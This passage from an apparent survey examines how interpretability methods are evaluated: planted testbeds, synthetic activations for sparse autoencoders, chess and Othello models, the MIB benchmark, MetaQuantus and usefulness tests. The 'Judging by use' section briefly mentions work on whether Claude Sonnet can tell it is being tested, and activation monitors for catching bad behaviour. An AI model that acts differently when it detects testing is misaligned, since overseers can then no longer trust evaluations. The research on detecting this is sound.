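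### What a failure means, and tuning to the testbed

Supporters of planted tests often argue that a tool's failures are informative even if its successes are not. Zhong and colleagues, for instance, reason that a tool that struggles in a simple, controlled setting is unlikely to cope with a harder one. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the planted network is easier in every respect. It can be harder for some tools if its gradients are unusually small or its language abilities are damaged. X-Proportion shows that a method can also fail because the answer key is wrong for the ablation the method uses.

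A method can also succeed on a testbed because researchers have tuned it to that testbed's peculiarities. To measure this effect, Zhong and colleagues let an AI agent run 78 experiments over about 25 hours to improve a method on one set of models, which made decisions about buying cars and gave no explanations. They then tested the improved method on models it had not been tuned on.

| Models tested | Relevance patching | Tuned method | Gain (points) |
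|---|---|---|---|
| Car purchases, no explanations | 80.7% | 82.7% | 2.0 |
| Other kinds of decision | 79.2% | 80.6% | 1.4 |
| Misleading explanations | 78.7% | 79.5% | 0.8 |

The gain shrank on the new models but did not disappear, although most of it was within the margin of error everywhere. Held-out tasks are therefore a useful safeguard, but all of these models share the same architecture, kind of rule and nearly the same training, so a method tuned to those features would pass. Szablewski and colleagues recommend a harder test, in which researchers plant the same behaviour in several ways, including by distillation, and try every method on each version.

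## Synthetic activations with known features

An SAE never sees the network it is meant to explain, only lists of numbers recorded from it. To test an SAE against a known answer, researchers can therefore leave out the network and make up the numbers. They choose a set of features and give each one a direction. For every sample they decide which features are active and how strongly, add up the directions, and give the SAE only the sum:

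$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i d_i + b.$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $c_i$ is its strength in this sample (zero if the feature is inactive), and $b$ is an optional constant offset. After training the SAE, researchers compare its directions with the $d_i$ and its activity with the $c_i$.

The difficult case has more features than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can learn this arrangement in training. They trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was inactive 90% of the time, the network represented all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition.

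Superposition makes features interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.31, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at 0.31 along each neighbour. This interference does little harm if few features are active at once, because a threshold can remove the small readings. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results carry over to real networks, but synthetic tests of SAEs assume superposition.

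Early tests of this kind were small. Heap and colleagues, for example, used a 2022 recipe with 512 features in 256 dimensions, about five active at a time. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a much larger standard dataset, SynthSAEBench-16k, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active per sample. Of these features, 10,880 form 128 family trees. A child can be active only when its parent is, much as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and at most one child of each parent is active at a time. The most common features are active in about 40% of samples and the rarest in about 1 in 2,000. Features also have weak random correlations with one another.

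The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter as many as there are features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect real models to have more features than any SAE has latents. Training one takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single GPU.

### Two recovery scores

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well the SAE's directions match the true ones. It pairs latents with features one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity, and averages the absolute cosines:

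$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)}\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} |w_j^\top d_i|,$$

where $w_j$ is the direction of latent $j$, $L$ is the number of latents and $N$ the number of features. (The score of the same name for disentangled codes compares activity instead of directions.)

The second score, firing F1, measures whether latents fire at the right times. It matches each latent to the feature with the closest direction, treats the latent's firing as a yes-or-no prediction of that feature, and averages the F1 over latents.

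Suppose there are three features at right angles: "animal" with strength 3, "dog" with strength 4, and "music". In 100 samples, "animal" is active 40 times, "dog" is active in 20 of those 40, and "music" is active 30 times. An SAE has learned three latents. The first points along "animal" but fires only when "dog" is inactive. The second fires when "dog" is active and points along $0.6\,d_{\text{animal}} + 0.8\,d_{\text{dog}}$. The third matches "music" exactly.

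| Latent | Matched feature | Cosine | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Animal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Second | Dog | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Third | Music | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | | 0.93 | | | 0.89 |

This SAE reconstructs every sample perfectly, because the second latent at strength 5 gives exactly 3 units of "animal" and 4 of "dog". This is another case of feature absorption, and the fault shows up in both recovery scores.

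A second SAE has three perfect directions, but its "music" latent also fires weakly on 60 samples without music. Its MCC is 1. The music latent's precision is 30/90, so its F1 is 0.5 and the average F1 is 0.83. The second SAE therefore scores higher than the first on MCC but lower on firing F1. Even when all the true features are known, someone has to decide whether it matters more that the directions are right or that the latents fire on the right samples.

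MCC also doesn't account for features that the SAE has too few latents to represent. An SAE with 4,096 latents can score 1 on data with 16,384 features while missing three-quarters of them.

### Good reconstruction, few features

Korznikov and colleagues used simpler data for their recovery experiment. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made the features fire independently, about 20 at a time. They gave each SAE the advantage of settings that matched the data, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

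In the first setting, all features were equally common. The BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK recovered 99.9%, so the task was possible. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter limit, which applies to each sample instead of a whole batch, leaves fewer alternative solutions for training to find.

The second setting is the more realistic one mentioned in the introduction, where all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Feature frequencies ranged from about 6% of samples to about 1 in 300,000. TopK recovered 43% of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU (which learns a firing threshold for each latent) and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%, and nearly all of those were among the most frequent.

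The second result is less serious than it sounds, because the count gives every feature equal weight. Under this distribution, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most frequent 43% for about 99%. An SAE that had learned only common features could therefore describe much of the activity correctly. A typical feature fired once in about 2,200 samples, so missing it barely affects the reconstruction. This explanation doesn't apply to the first setting, where every feature mattered equally and the SAE recovered almost none of them despite explaining 67% of the variance, which many would consider respectable.

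### Different data, different winners

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that SAEs that reconstruct activations well don't always recover the features well, but they got a different ranking. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 on SynthSAEBench-16k despite reconstructing poorly. In Korznikov and colleagues' equal-frequency setting, Matryoshka SAEs recovered 0.03% of the features (one in 3,200), according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

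Hierarchy probably explains why the two studies favor different SAEs. The nested dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE push general concepts such as "animal" into the first few latents. This design suits SynthSAEBench-16k, where two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, but Korznikov and colleagues' features have no hierarchy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that Matryoshka's lead persisted through many changes to the data, including a deeper hierarchy, but they do not describe a test with the hierarchy removed. They also did not test plain TopK, which performed best in Korznikov and colleagues' study.

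The amount of interference differs too. If $k$ features with random directions are active in $D$ dimensions, each at strength 1, their combined effect along any other direction is typically about $\sqrt{k/D}$. This interference is $\sqrt{20/100}\approx 0.45$ in Korznikov and colleagues' data and $\sqrt{34/768}\approx 0.21$ in SynthSAEBench-16k. In more realistic data, correlations and hierarchy would probably make recovery harder, but more dimensions would make it easier, contrary to Korznikov and colleagues' argument that such data would only make it harder. If 160 features were active at once in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the interference would be about 0.26.

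The two studies' percentages are not comparable either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* warns against treating them as a common recovery rate, since the data, SAE designs and matching rules differ. A latent with a cosine of 0.79 adds 0.79 to the sum that MCC averages, but Korznikov and colleagues would not count it because it falls below their 0.8 cutoff. The trained SAEs that Chanin later tested on SynthSAEBench-16k had MCCs between 0.56 and 0.79, so the average match in every one was below that cutoff.

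No SAE was very accurate at detecting when features were active. The best F1 was about 0.88, while classifiers trained with labels on the same activations averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The information was available in a simple linear form, but the SAEs did not fully extract it. Allowing more active latents improved recall and reduced precision, as it does in language models.

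Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time. They take the latent that best fits the activity, subtract its contribution, and repeat with the remainder. These SAEs had the highest explained variance of the five designs but poor MCC and F1. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. With fewer dimensions, the features overlapped more, and reconstruction became less accurate for the other designs but more accurate for Matching Pursuit, even as its MCC and F1 fell.

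When directions overlap heavily, some latent will nearly always point roughly along the unexplained part of the activation, whether or not its feature is present. An SAE that chooses latents in sequence can use these chance alignments to improve reconstruction. On a language model, a researcher would have seen only the improvement and might well have reported it as progress.

The ranking also depended on how much a feature's strength varied from sample to sample. When strength varied widely, the oldest design, with a simple penalty on latent strengths, had the best MCC, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not know why.

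### Testing the metrics against the answer

Researchers can also use known features to test the metrics they apply to real models. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench-16k, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and built synthetic versions of three SAEBench metrics. A sparse probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether either of two features is, since a human concept such as "the letter L" may combine a feature for the capital with one for the lower-case letter. The targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tasks use four children of the same parent in place of four professions. The spurious correlation removal (SCR) tasks use pairs of features from different trees. A valid metric should rank the 35 SAEs in much the same order as MCC or firing F1 does.

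Chanin added four SAEs whose places in the ranking are known in advance. Three are damaged, two with random weights and one with a shuffled decoder. The fourth is an oracle that contains the first 4,096 true directions and returns their exact strengths, so its MCC and F1 are both 1.

Chanin also ran negative controls. An SAE with 4,096 latents should learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features, so the controls are tasks about rarer features, which the SAE presumably does not represent. A better SAE should have no advantage on these tasks. If a metric still correlates with MCC on them, it probably reflects something other than how well the SAE has learned its own features.

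The table gives Spearman correlations with MCC among the 35 trained SAEs, using single features for sparse probing.

| Metric | Features within the SAE's capacity | Negative control |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Sparse probing, 4 latents | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| TPP, 100 latents removed | 0.46 | 0.75 |
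| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.65 | – |
| SCR, 100 latents removed | −0.15 | – |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | −0.64 | – |

Sparse probing behaves as it should, with clear correlations in the first column and weak ones in the second. But with 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE scored above 99% on single features, even though their MCCs differed widely, so the metric can hardly distinguish good SAEs from very good ones.

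TPP has no relation to MCC at its usual setting of 10 latents, and at every setting it tracks MCC better on the features the SAE is not supposed to have. Its correlation with firing F1 is even worse, at −0.69 with 10 latents. Chanin counts a metric as valid if it tracks either recovery score, and TPP does not meet even this lenient standard.

At its usual setting, SCR ranks the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, though its results otherwise look acceptable. When the test removes 500 latents, better SAEs tend to get worse scores. The oracle may rank low because it stores the unwanted feature in a single latent, so removing ten latents also deletes nine unrelated features. An SAE that spreads the unwanted feature over several latents would lose fewer unrelated ones. If so, the problem is that the number of latents is fixed in advance, and a version that removed only as many as necessary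 might work better. SCR has no negative control because the task needs samples in which the rare features occur together, and they almost never do.

### How much depends on the synthetic model

Nobody knows how often a language model's features fire or how much their strengths vary, so Chanin repeated the test on three other plausible versions of the data. One halved the firing rates, one raised them by half, and one made the strengths 2.5 times as variable. The correlations with MCC among trained SAEs changed a lot.

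| Synthetic model | SCR, 10 latents removed | Sparse probing, 16 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| More variable strengths | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Half the firing rates | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Higher firing rates | −0.10 | 1.00 |

Chanin gives SCR's swing from 0.90 to −0.10 as a further reason to avoid it, and says that noise from sampling the tasks cannot explain the change. But each new version had only five trained SAEs and one random seed. With five SAEs, a correlation of 0.90 means the perfect order with one pair of neighbours swapped, and a random order does at least that well one time in 24. Sparse probing moved just as far, from 0.00 to 1.00, but Chanin discounts the 0.00 because MCC did not rise or fall steadily with sparsity in that version. That may be right, but the same few SAEs cannot be strong evidence against SCR if they are no evidence against sparse probing. The oracle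 and the 35 SAEs of the main test are stronger evidence against SCR.

The damaged SAEs can make a metric look better than it is. On the data with half the firing rates, adding them and the oracle raised sparse probing's correlation from 0.00 to 0.68.

Even the negative control depends on the data. When Chanin included the damaged SAEs and the oracle, sparse probing's correlation on the rare features rose from 0.23 in the standard version to 0.73 with higher firing rates. Once the rare features fire often enough, a classifier can detect them through features that tend to occur with them.

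Synthetic activations are made-up lists of numbers with no accompanying text or language model, so two widely used metrics cannot be tested on them. Automated interpretation needs text for a language model to label, and RAVEL needs a language model in which to edit facts.

### Chess and Othello

Models that play board games are a middle case. Their internal activity comes from ordinary training, so nobody chose the features, but the rules of the game determine the state of the board after every move. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used one model trained on 16 million human chess games and another trained on 20 million random Othello games, with the games given only as lists of moves. The chess model still makes a legal move 99.8% of the time, and simple classifiers can recover the position of the pieces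 from its internal activity.

The study scores SAEs on properties such as "there is a knight on f3". Coverage finds the latent that best detects each property and averages the F1 scores:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\max_{i}\,F_1(\text{latent } i;\, g),$$

where $G$ is the list of properties and a latent counts as "on" above a chosen fraction of its maximum. Board reconstruction uses many latents together. From 1,000 games, it collects every latent that detects some property with at least 95% precision. On 1,000 new games, it predicts a property whenever any of its latents is on, and measures the F1 of the resulting board.

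| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Classifiers trained with labels | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The gap between the trained and random networks is far wider than for most metrics on language models. Coverage and reconstruction scores differ because many latents respond to a combination of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3. When such a latent is active, there is almost always a knight on f3, but it is inactive on most boards that have one there. It therefore helps reconstruction but scores poorly on coverage. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the model represents single pieces or combinations, which can't be determined from the rules of chess.

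Some of the properties Karvonen and colleagues chose are poor tests of an SAE. Classifiers trained on labelled data reached an F1 of only 0.67 for pins and 0.68 for forks, so the chess model may not represent these tactics clearly. If it doesn't, failing to find them would be weak evidence against the SAE. Other properties are too easy to detect. The best latent for whether the player still has a queen scored 0.96 on the trained network and 0.93 on the random one, because the answer can largely be inferred from the list of moves. The positions of pieces that have not moved are also too easy. An SAE on the chess model's first layer, which contains very little information about the board, scored 0.52 on reconstruction when pieces on their starting squares counted and 0.01 when they did not.

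Results on board games also don't confirm either synthetic ranking. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which introduced Matryoshka SAEs, found them about level with four other designs on the chess model up to 150 active latents and somewhat worse above that. It notes that 150 is already many for a model with only 512 dimensions.

The choice of denominator can distort even these scores. According to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), the evaluation code divides Othello coverage by 192 properties, three for each square, although only 128 remain once empty squares are left out, so the highest possible score is 128/192, or 0.67. If the same maximum applies to the published 0.52, the SAE reached 78% of it and was much closer to the labelled classifiers than it appears in the table.

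## Shared benchmarks and the choice of a common standard

Planted mechanisms and synthetic activations provide a correct answer to check against, but only for models built for the purpose. Most published results concern ordinary models, and researchers have to agree on how to score those results before they can compare them. Some propose a single shared benchmark. Others propose testing the metrics before relying on them, judging methods by their usefulness, or choosing a metric that suits the setting where people will use the explanation.

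### One benchmark for everyone

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has one track for circuits and one for single variables inside a model. The benchmark specifies four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, along with the tasks, the prompts, and a counterfactual for each prompt (a second prompt that supplies the replacement signals). Research groups used to choose these for themselves. Final scores come from a private test set.

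In the circuit track, a method supplies circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's edges. Let $f(k)$ be the faithfulness ratio, with the fully ablated baseline subtracted, for the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges. There are two scores, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD):

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(k)|\,dk.$$

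If one method's circuits have a ratio of about 1.5 at every size and another's have 0.8, the first method scores better on CPR (1.5 against 0.8) but worse on CMD (0.5 against 0.2), where lower is better. Mueller and colleagues wanted both metrics because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two aims, finding the parts that help with a task and finding every part that affects it.

EAP-IG did best on average. Its CMD on the indirect object task was between 0.01 and 0.04, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. The ranking was different on the benchmark's InterpBench-style model, which has a planted circuit. Measuring the effect of every edge exactly gave the best CMD on GPT-2 small (0.02), but its AUC on the planted circuit was 0.28, below the 0.44 of random scores. Mueller and colleagues ran this slow method on fewer examples, which may partly explain the low AUC.

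The second track tests whether a method can locate one variable, such as the carried digit in an addition. If the method has found the right place, inserting the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, into the model's run on 17 + 25 should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, as in the XOR example earlier. The table shows this score for locating the variable for a city's country in Llama-3.1, averaged over layers. The last row comes from a 2025 competition on the benchmark, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025).

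| Where the method looks for the variable | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole activity vector | 47% |
| Selected SAE latents | 50% |
| Selected ordinary dimensions | 53% |
| Directions learned with supervision | 58% |
| The same, with a non-linear map in training | 70% |

SAE latents did no better than ordinary dimensions, a useful result that was hard to establish when each paper chose its own test. The winning entry's result is harder to interpret, because a non-linear map can find variables the model does not contain, as Sutter and colleagues had proved. Arad and colleagues warn of this and ask for more controls.

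### What the benchmark settles by convention

Mueller and colleagues defend replacing signals with counterfactual ones on the grounds that a component then only takes values it could really have. But circuits found with that ablation also scored better than those found by replacing signals with averages, as one would expect when the search resembles the test. They say no output measure is perfect, including the logit difference they use, and acknowledge that both the measure and the counterfactual help define the task.

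The weighting of circuit sizes is less well justified. With the sizes MIB uses, the circuit that keeps half of the edges carries 40% of the total weight. All the circuits with 1% of the edges or fewer together carry 1.4%, though these are the ones a person might hope to understand. The weighting also explains the score of random circuits, since a circuit that recovers nothing until it includes the whole model gets a CMD of 0.75.

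A single leaderboard entry can combine scores from two different explanations. In the competition results, EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 on the indirect object task in Gemma-2. CMD cannot be smaller than the distance between CPR and 1, which here is 2.2, so the two scores must come from different series of circuits. Presumably both series were built from the same edge scores, ranked by signed value for CPR and by absolute value for CMD. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner among the entries because the best method depended on the metric.

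Later results support this. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compared its method, JuntaLearner, with a rival, MAttr, on twelve combinations of model and task. MAttr had the higher CPR. On CMD, where lower is better, JuntaLearner averaged about 0.24 and MAttr about 0.92, which is worse than recovering nothing. MAttr's circuits perform the task more strongly than the full model does, which increases CPR but counts as error in CMD.

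Vaidyanathan and colleagues also propose a third summary, which gives small circuits more weight and ignores overshoot. It can rank circuits differently from both of the others. For subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, they compared circuits that work from the smallest size upwards with circuits that do nothing until about 1% of the model and then overshoot. The second group scored better on CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and very slightly better on CMD, but the first scored better on the new summary (0.76 against 0.59). On the twelve MIB combinations, though, MAttr did better on the new summary of faithfulness. JuntaLearner did better on two further measures that its authors introduced, which ablate the circuit itself. JuntaLearner's training also ablates the circuit, while MAttr's training ablates everything else, as a faithfulness test does. Evidently, people still add metrics that suit their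 method even when they use a common benchmark.

MIB has made it easier to compare methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* could take scores for competing methods from the original MIB paper. It reports that its own method, RelP, had the best CMD on three of five Llama tasks and the second best on the other two. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports scores comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG on the same two metrics.

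A shared benchmark can still miss whatever it was not designed to measure. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how often circuits reproduce a model's right answers and its mistakes. On hard science questions from MIB, a circuit with 1% of Gemma-2's edges gave the model's answer on 80% of the questions the model got right, but on only 54% of those it got wrong. Such gaps arise partly because models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, and some gaps shrank or disappeared when the comparison was limited to answers of similar confidence. They persisted on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, where four circuits under mean ablation matched at least 97% of the right answers and at most 42% of the mistakes. The usual score is therefore of little use to someone who wants to know why a model fails.

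### Testing the metric first

MetaQuantus, a procedure built by Hedström and colleagues, checks attribution metrics before anyone uses them to rank methods. A metric should ignore minor changes and react to changes that disrupt the explanation. Hedström and colleagues tell the two apart by the model's prediction, which they can observe, and count a change as minor if the predicted class stays the same and disruptive if it doesn't.

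1. Score several attribution methods on a set of images.
2. Add noise to the images, or multiply the model's weights by random factors, either slightly or heavily. Recompute the explanations and their scores, and repeat this several times.
3. After minor changes, check that the scores have the same distribution and that the methods keep their ranks.
4. After disruptive changes, check that the distribution differs and that the scores are worse.
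5. Average the four results, each of which runs from 0 to 1.

The table gives the results for two faithfulness metrics on ImageNet photographs, with noise in the weights. Pixel flipping is a deletion test.

| | Same distribution (minor) | Same ranks (minor) | Different distribution (disruptive) | Worse scores (disruptive) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 0.52 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
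| Faithfulness correlation | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The most damaging results are in the second column. With three attribution methods, two random rankings would agree on a third of the positions on average. Faithfulness correlation ranked the methods no more consistently than that after a change too small to alter the prediction. It did well in the studies of scanned documents and tabular data, so part of the problem may be applying it to single photographs.

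The first column gives little indication of how noisy a metric is. It shows the average p-value from a Wilcoxon test, which compares paired scores. If the scores differ only by unbiased noise, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages about 0.5 regardless of the size of the noise. Both metrics are close to 0.5, which is about as high as a noisy metric can be expected to score.

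It is not obvious that scores should fall after a disruptive change to the model. MetaQuantus recomputes the explanation for the disturbed model, and the new explanation might be as faithful as the original. A deletion score would fall anyway, because the disturbed model gives the original class a lower probability, so deleting input features can't reduce that probability as much.

MetaQuantus tests a metric's reliability, not its validity, so a metric can do well without measuring anything about explanations. For example, a metric could ignore the explanation and return only the probability of the class the model first predicted. Minor changes would barely move this probability, and disruptive ones would nearly always lower it. Every attribution method would get the same score, so with ties broken in a fixed order the ranks would never change. The metric's four MetaQuantus results would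 be roughly 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, for an average near 0.87, which is higher than any metric in the ImageNet results. Passing MetaQuantus is therefore a weak reason to trust a metric, although failing it is a good reason to distrust one.

### Judging by use

A method can also be judged by whether it helps with a task that people care about, leaving aside whether its account of the model is true. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) improve classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They collected 113 datasets, which later became the basis of sae-probes, and tried conditions in which an SAE's ready-made concepts ought to help: little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. SAE-based classifiers won on some datasets, but with that many datasets, any extra method will win on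 some by luck. A better test is whether a researcher who picks the best classifier by validation score gains from having SAEs among the options. Kantamneni and colleagues found no consistent gain over a set of ordinary methods.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for detecting 500 concepts in text and for steering Gemma-2 models to write about them. A language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 on expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a 0 on any of the three makes the score 0. Asking for the concept in the prompt averaged 0.89, while sparse autoencoders (SAEs) averaged 0.17. In detection, using the difference between the model's average activations with and without the concept gave an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.70 for SAEs.

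Both gaps depended partly on how the latent was chosen. AxBench picked latents by their written labels. Using labelled examples to pick them instead raised the SAEs' detection score to about 0.91. For steering, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) separated latents that respond to a concept from latents that make the model write about it. Dropping those with little effect on the output made SAE steering two to three times as effective, close to supervised methods. The original AxBench result was therefore a fair measure of SAEs as people were using them, but it underrated what their dictionaries contain.

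The interpretability team at Google DeepMind has since reorganised around this kind of test. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team had given up on reverse-engineering whole models in favour of proxy tasks tied to concrete safety goals. One of his examples was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet can tell that it is being tested, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

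Developers can score a monitor that reads a model's internal activity by how much bad behaviour it catches and how many false alarms it raises, without settling whether its account of that activity is true. This is an advantage, but the score covers only the cases in the test. Jacovi and Goldberg's random highlights, which helped users by marking punctuation whenever the model was wrong, would also pass a test of usefulness, but they wouldn't help anyone repair the model. The tasks also need labels, which favours supervised methods. The main attraction of an SAE is that it might find a concept nobody thought to label, and neither Kantamneni and colleagues' main comparison nor AxBench measures that.

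### Choosing the metric for its setting

Shanklin and colleagues doubt that there is one right metric to agree on. Two faithfulness metrics could disagree because researchers mean different things by faithfulness, because they share a meaning but specify it differently for different purposes, or because they measure the same quantity with different errors. They argue for the second reason. All eight metrics they examined count an explanation as accurate if the model's scores support the explanation's claim, so the meaning is shared. Each metric defines its own quantity exactly, so measurement error does not explain the disagreement.

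Comprehensiveness tests whether the highlighted words are necessary for the prediction, while sufficiency tests whether they are enough for it. The highlighting alone doesn't indicate which is meant, so the instruction to "be accurate" is incomplete until someone decides what the highlighting is meant to show. Knowing how the explanation will be used can help them decide.

A US lender that turns down an applicant for credit must send a notice giving the "principal reasons", and official guidance requires these to describe accurately the factors the lender scored. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose them. Their method takes the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant, uses Shapley values to divide it among the factors, and names the factors with the largest shares.

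The setting strongly favours a reference applicant who only just qualified. The notice explains why the lender denied the application rather than approving it, and it is supposed to show applicants where they fell short. One example method in the guidance also compares the applicant with people at or just above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows a reference applicant who only just qualified, though its worked illustration uses a much stronger one, at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor.

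How to treat factors that act together is still an open question. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points of risk (in log-odds) only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in risk if only this is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
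| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice that gave two reasons, chosen by Shapley share, would name late payments and enquiries. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the applicant would have no prompt to check it, although correcting it would help more than correcting either factor in the notice. Ranking by the last column names the first two factors, but correcting both lowers the risk by 4, no more than correcting one. This ranking would also assign no effect to either of two factors if either alone was enough to trigger a penalty. A third rule, to name the pair whose joint correction helps most, would choose late payments and one of the first two factors, which together lower the risk by 7 when corrected. The guidance prescribes no single method, and Shanklin and colleagues do not claim that one follows from the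 law's purposes. They also leave the justification of the scoring rule and the averaging for later work.

The argument works best where an explanation has a known reader and a legal or practical purpose. A paper that introduces a new attribution method usually has neither, and its authors could choose a setting after seeing which metric gives their method the best score. Stating the intended use before running the comparison would limit that.

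### What a report should state

All four proposals depend on readers being able to see the choices behind a score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) offers a ten-item checklist for attribution studies, based on five choices involved in designing a method: what it means for a feature to be absent, what the input is compared with, the path between the two, which perturbations count as nearby, and what quantity the method passes back through the network. Shanklin and colleagues would add a justification of the metric. Together with the earlier sections' recommendations on circuits, SAEs and disentanglement, these proposals can be reduced to five items.

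| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Claim | What the explanation asserts about the model, and why the intended use calls for that claim |
| Ablation | What replaces the removed parts, and whether the test keeps whole components or only the selected connections |
| Baseline | What counts as a score of zero, and how the simplest rival method does |
| Seeds | How many training runs and evaluation runs there were, and the smallest difference they can detect |
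| Null model | The score of a random explanation, or of the same method on a random network, at the same size |

The ablation entry needs the detail about connections because, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* points out, most studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, which lets the circuit score well by using connections the search never identified. The software *CircuitKIT* puts circuits from different search methods into one format, so that researchers can run the same checks on all of them. If authors also publish the faithfulness ratio at every circuit size, readers can compute CPR, CMD or a summary weighted towards small circuits.
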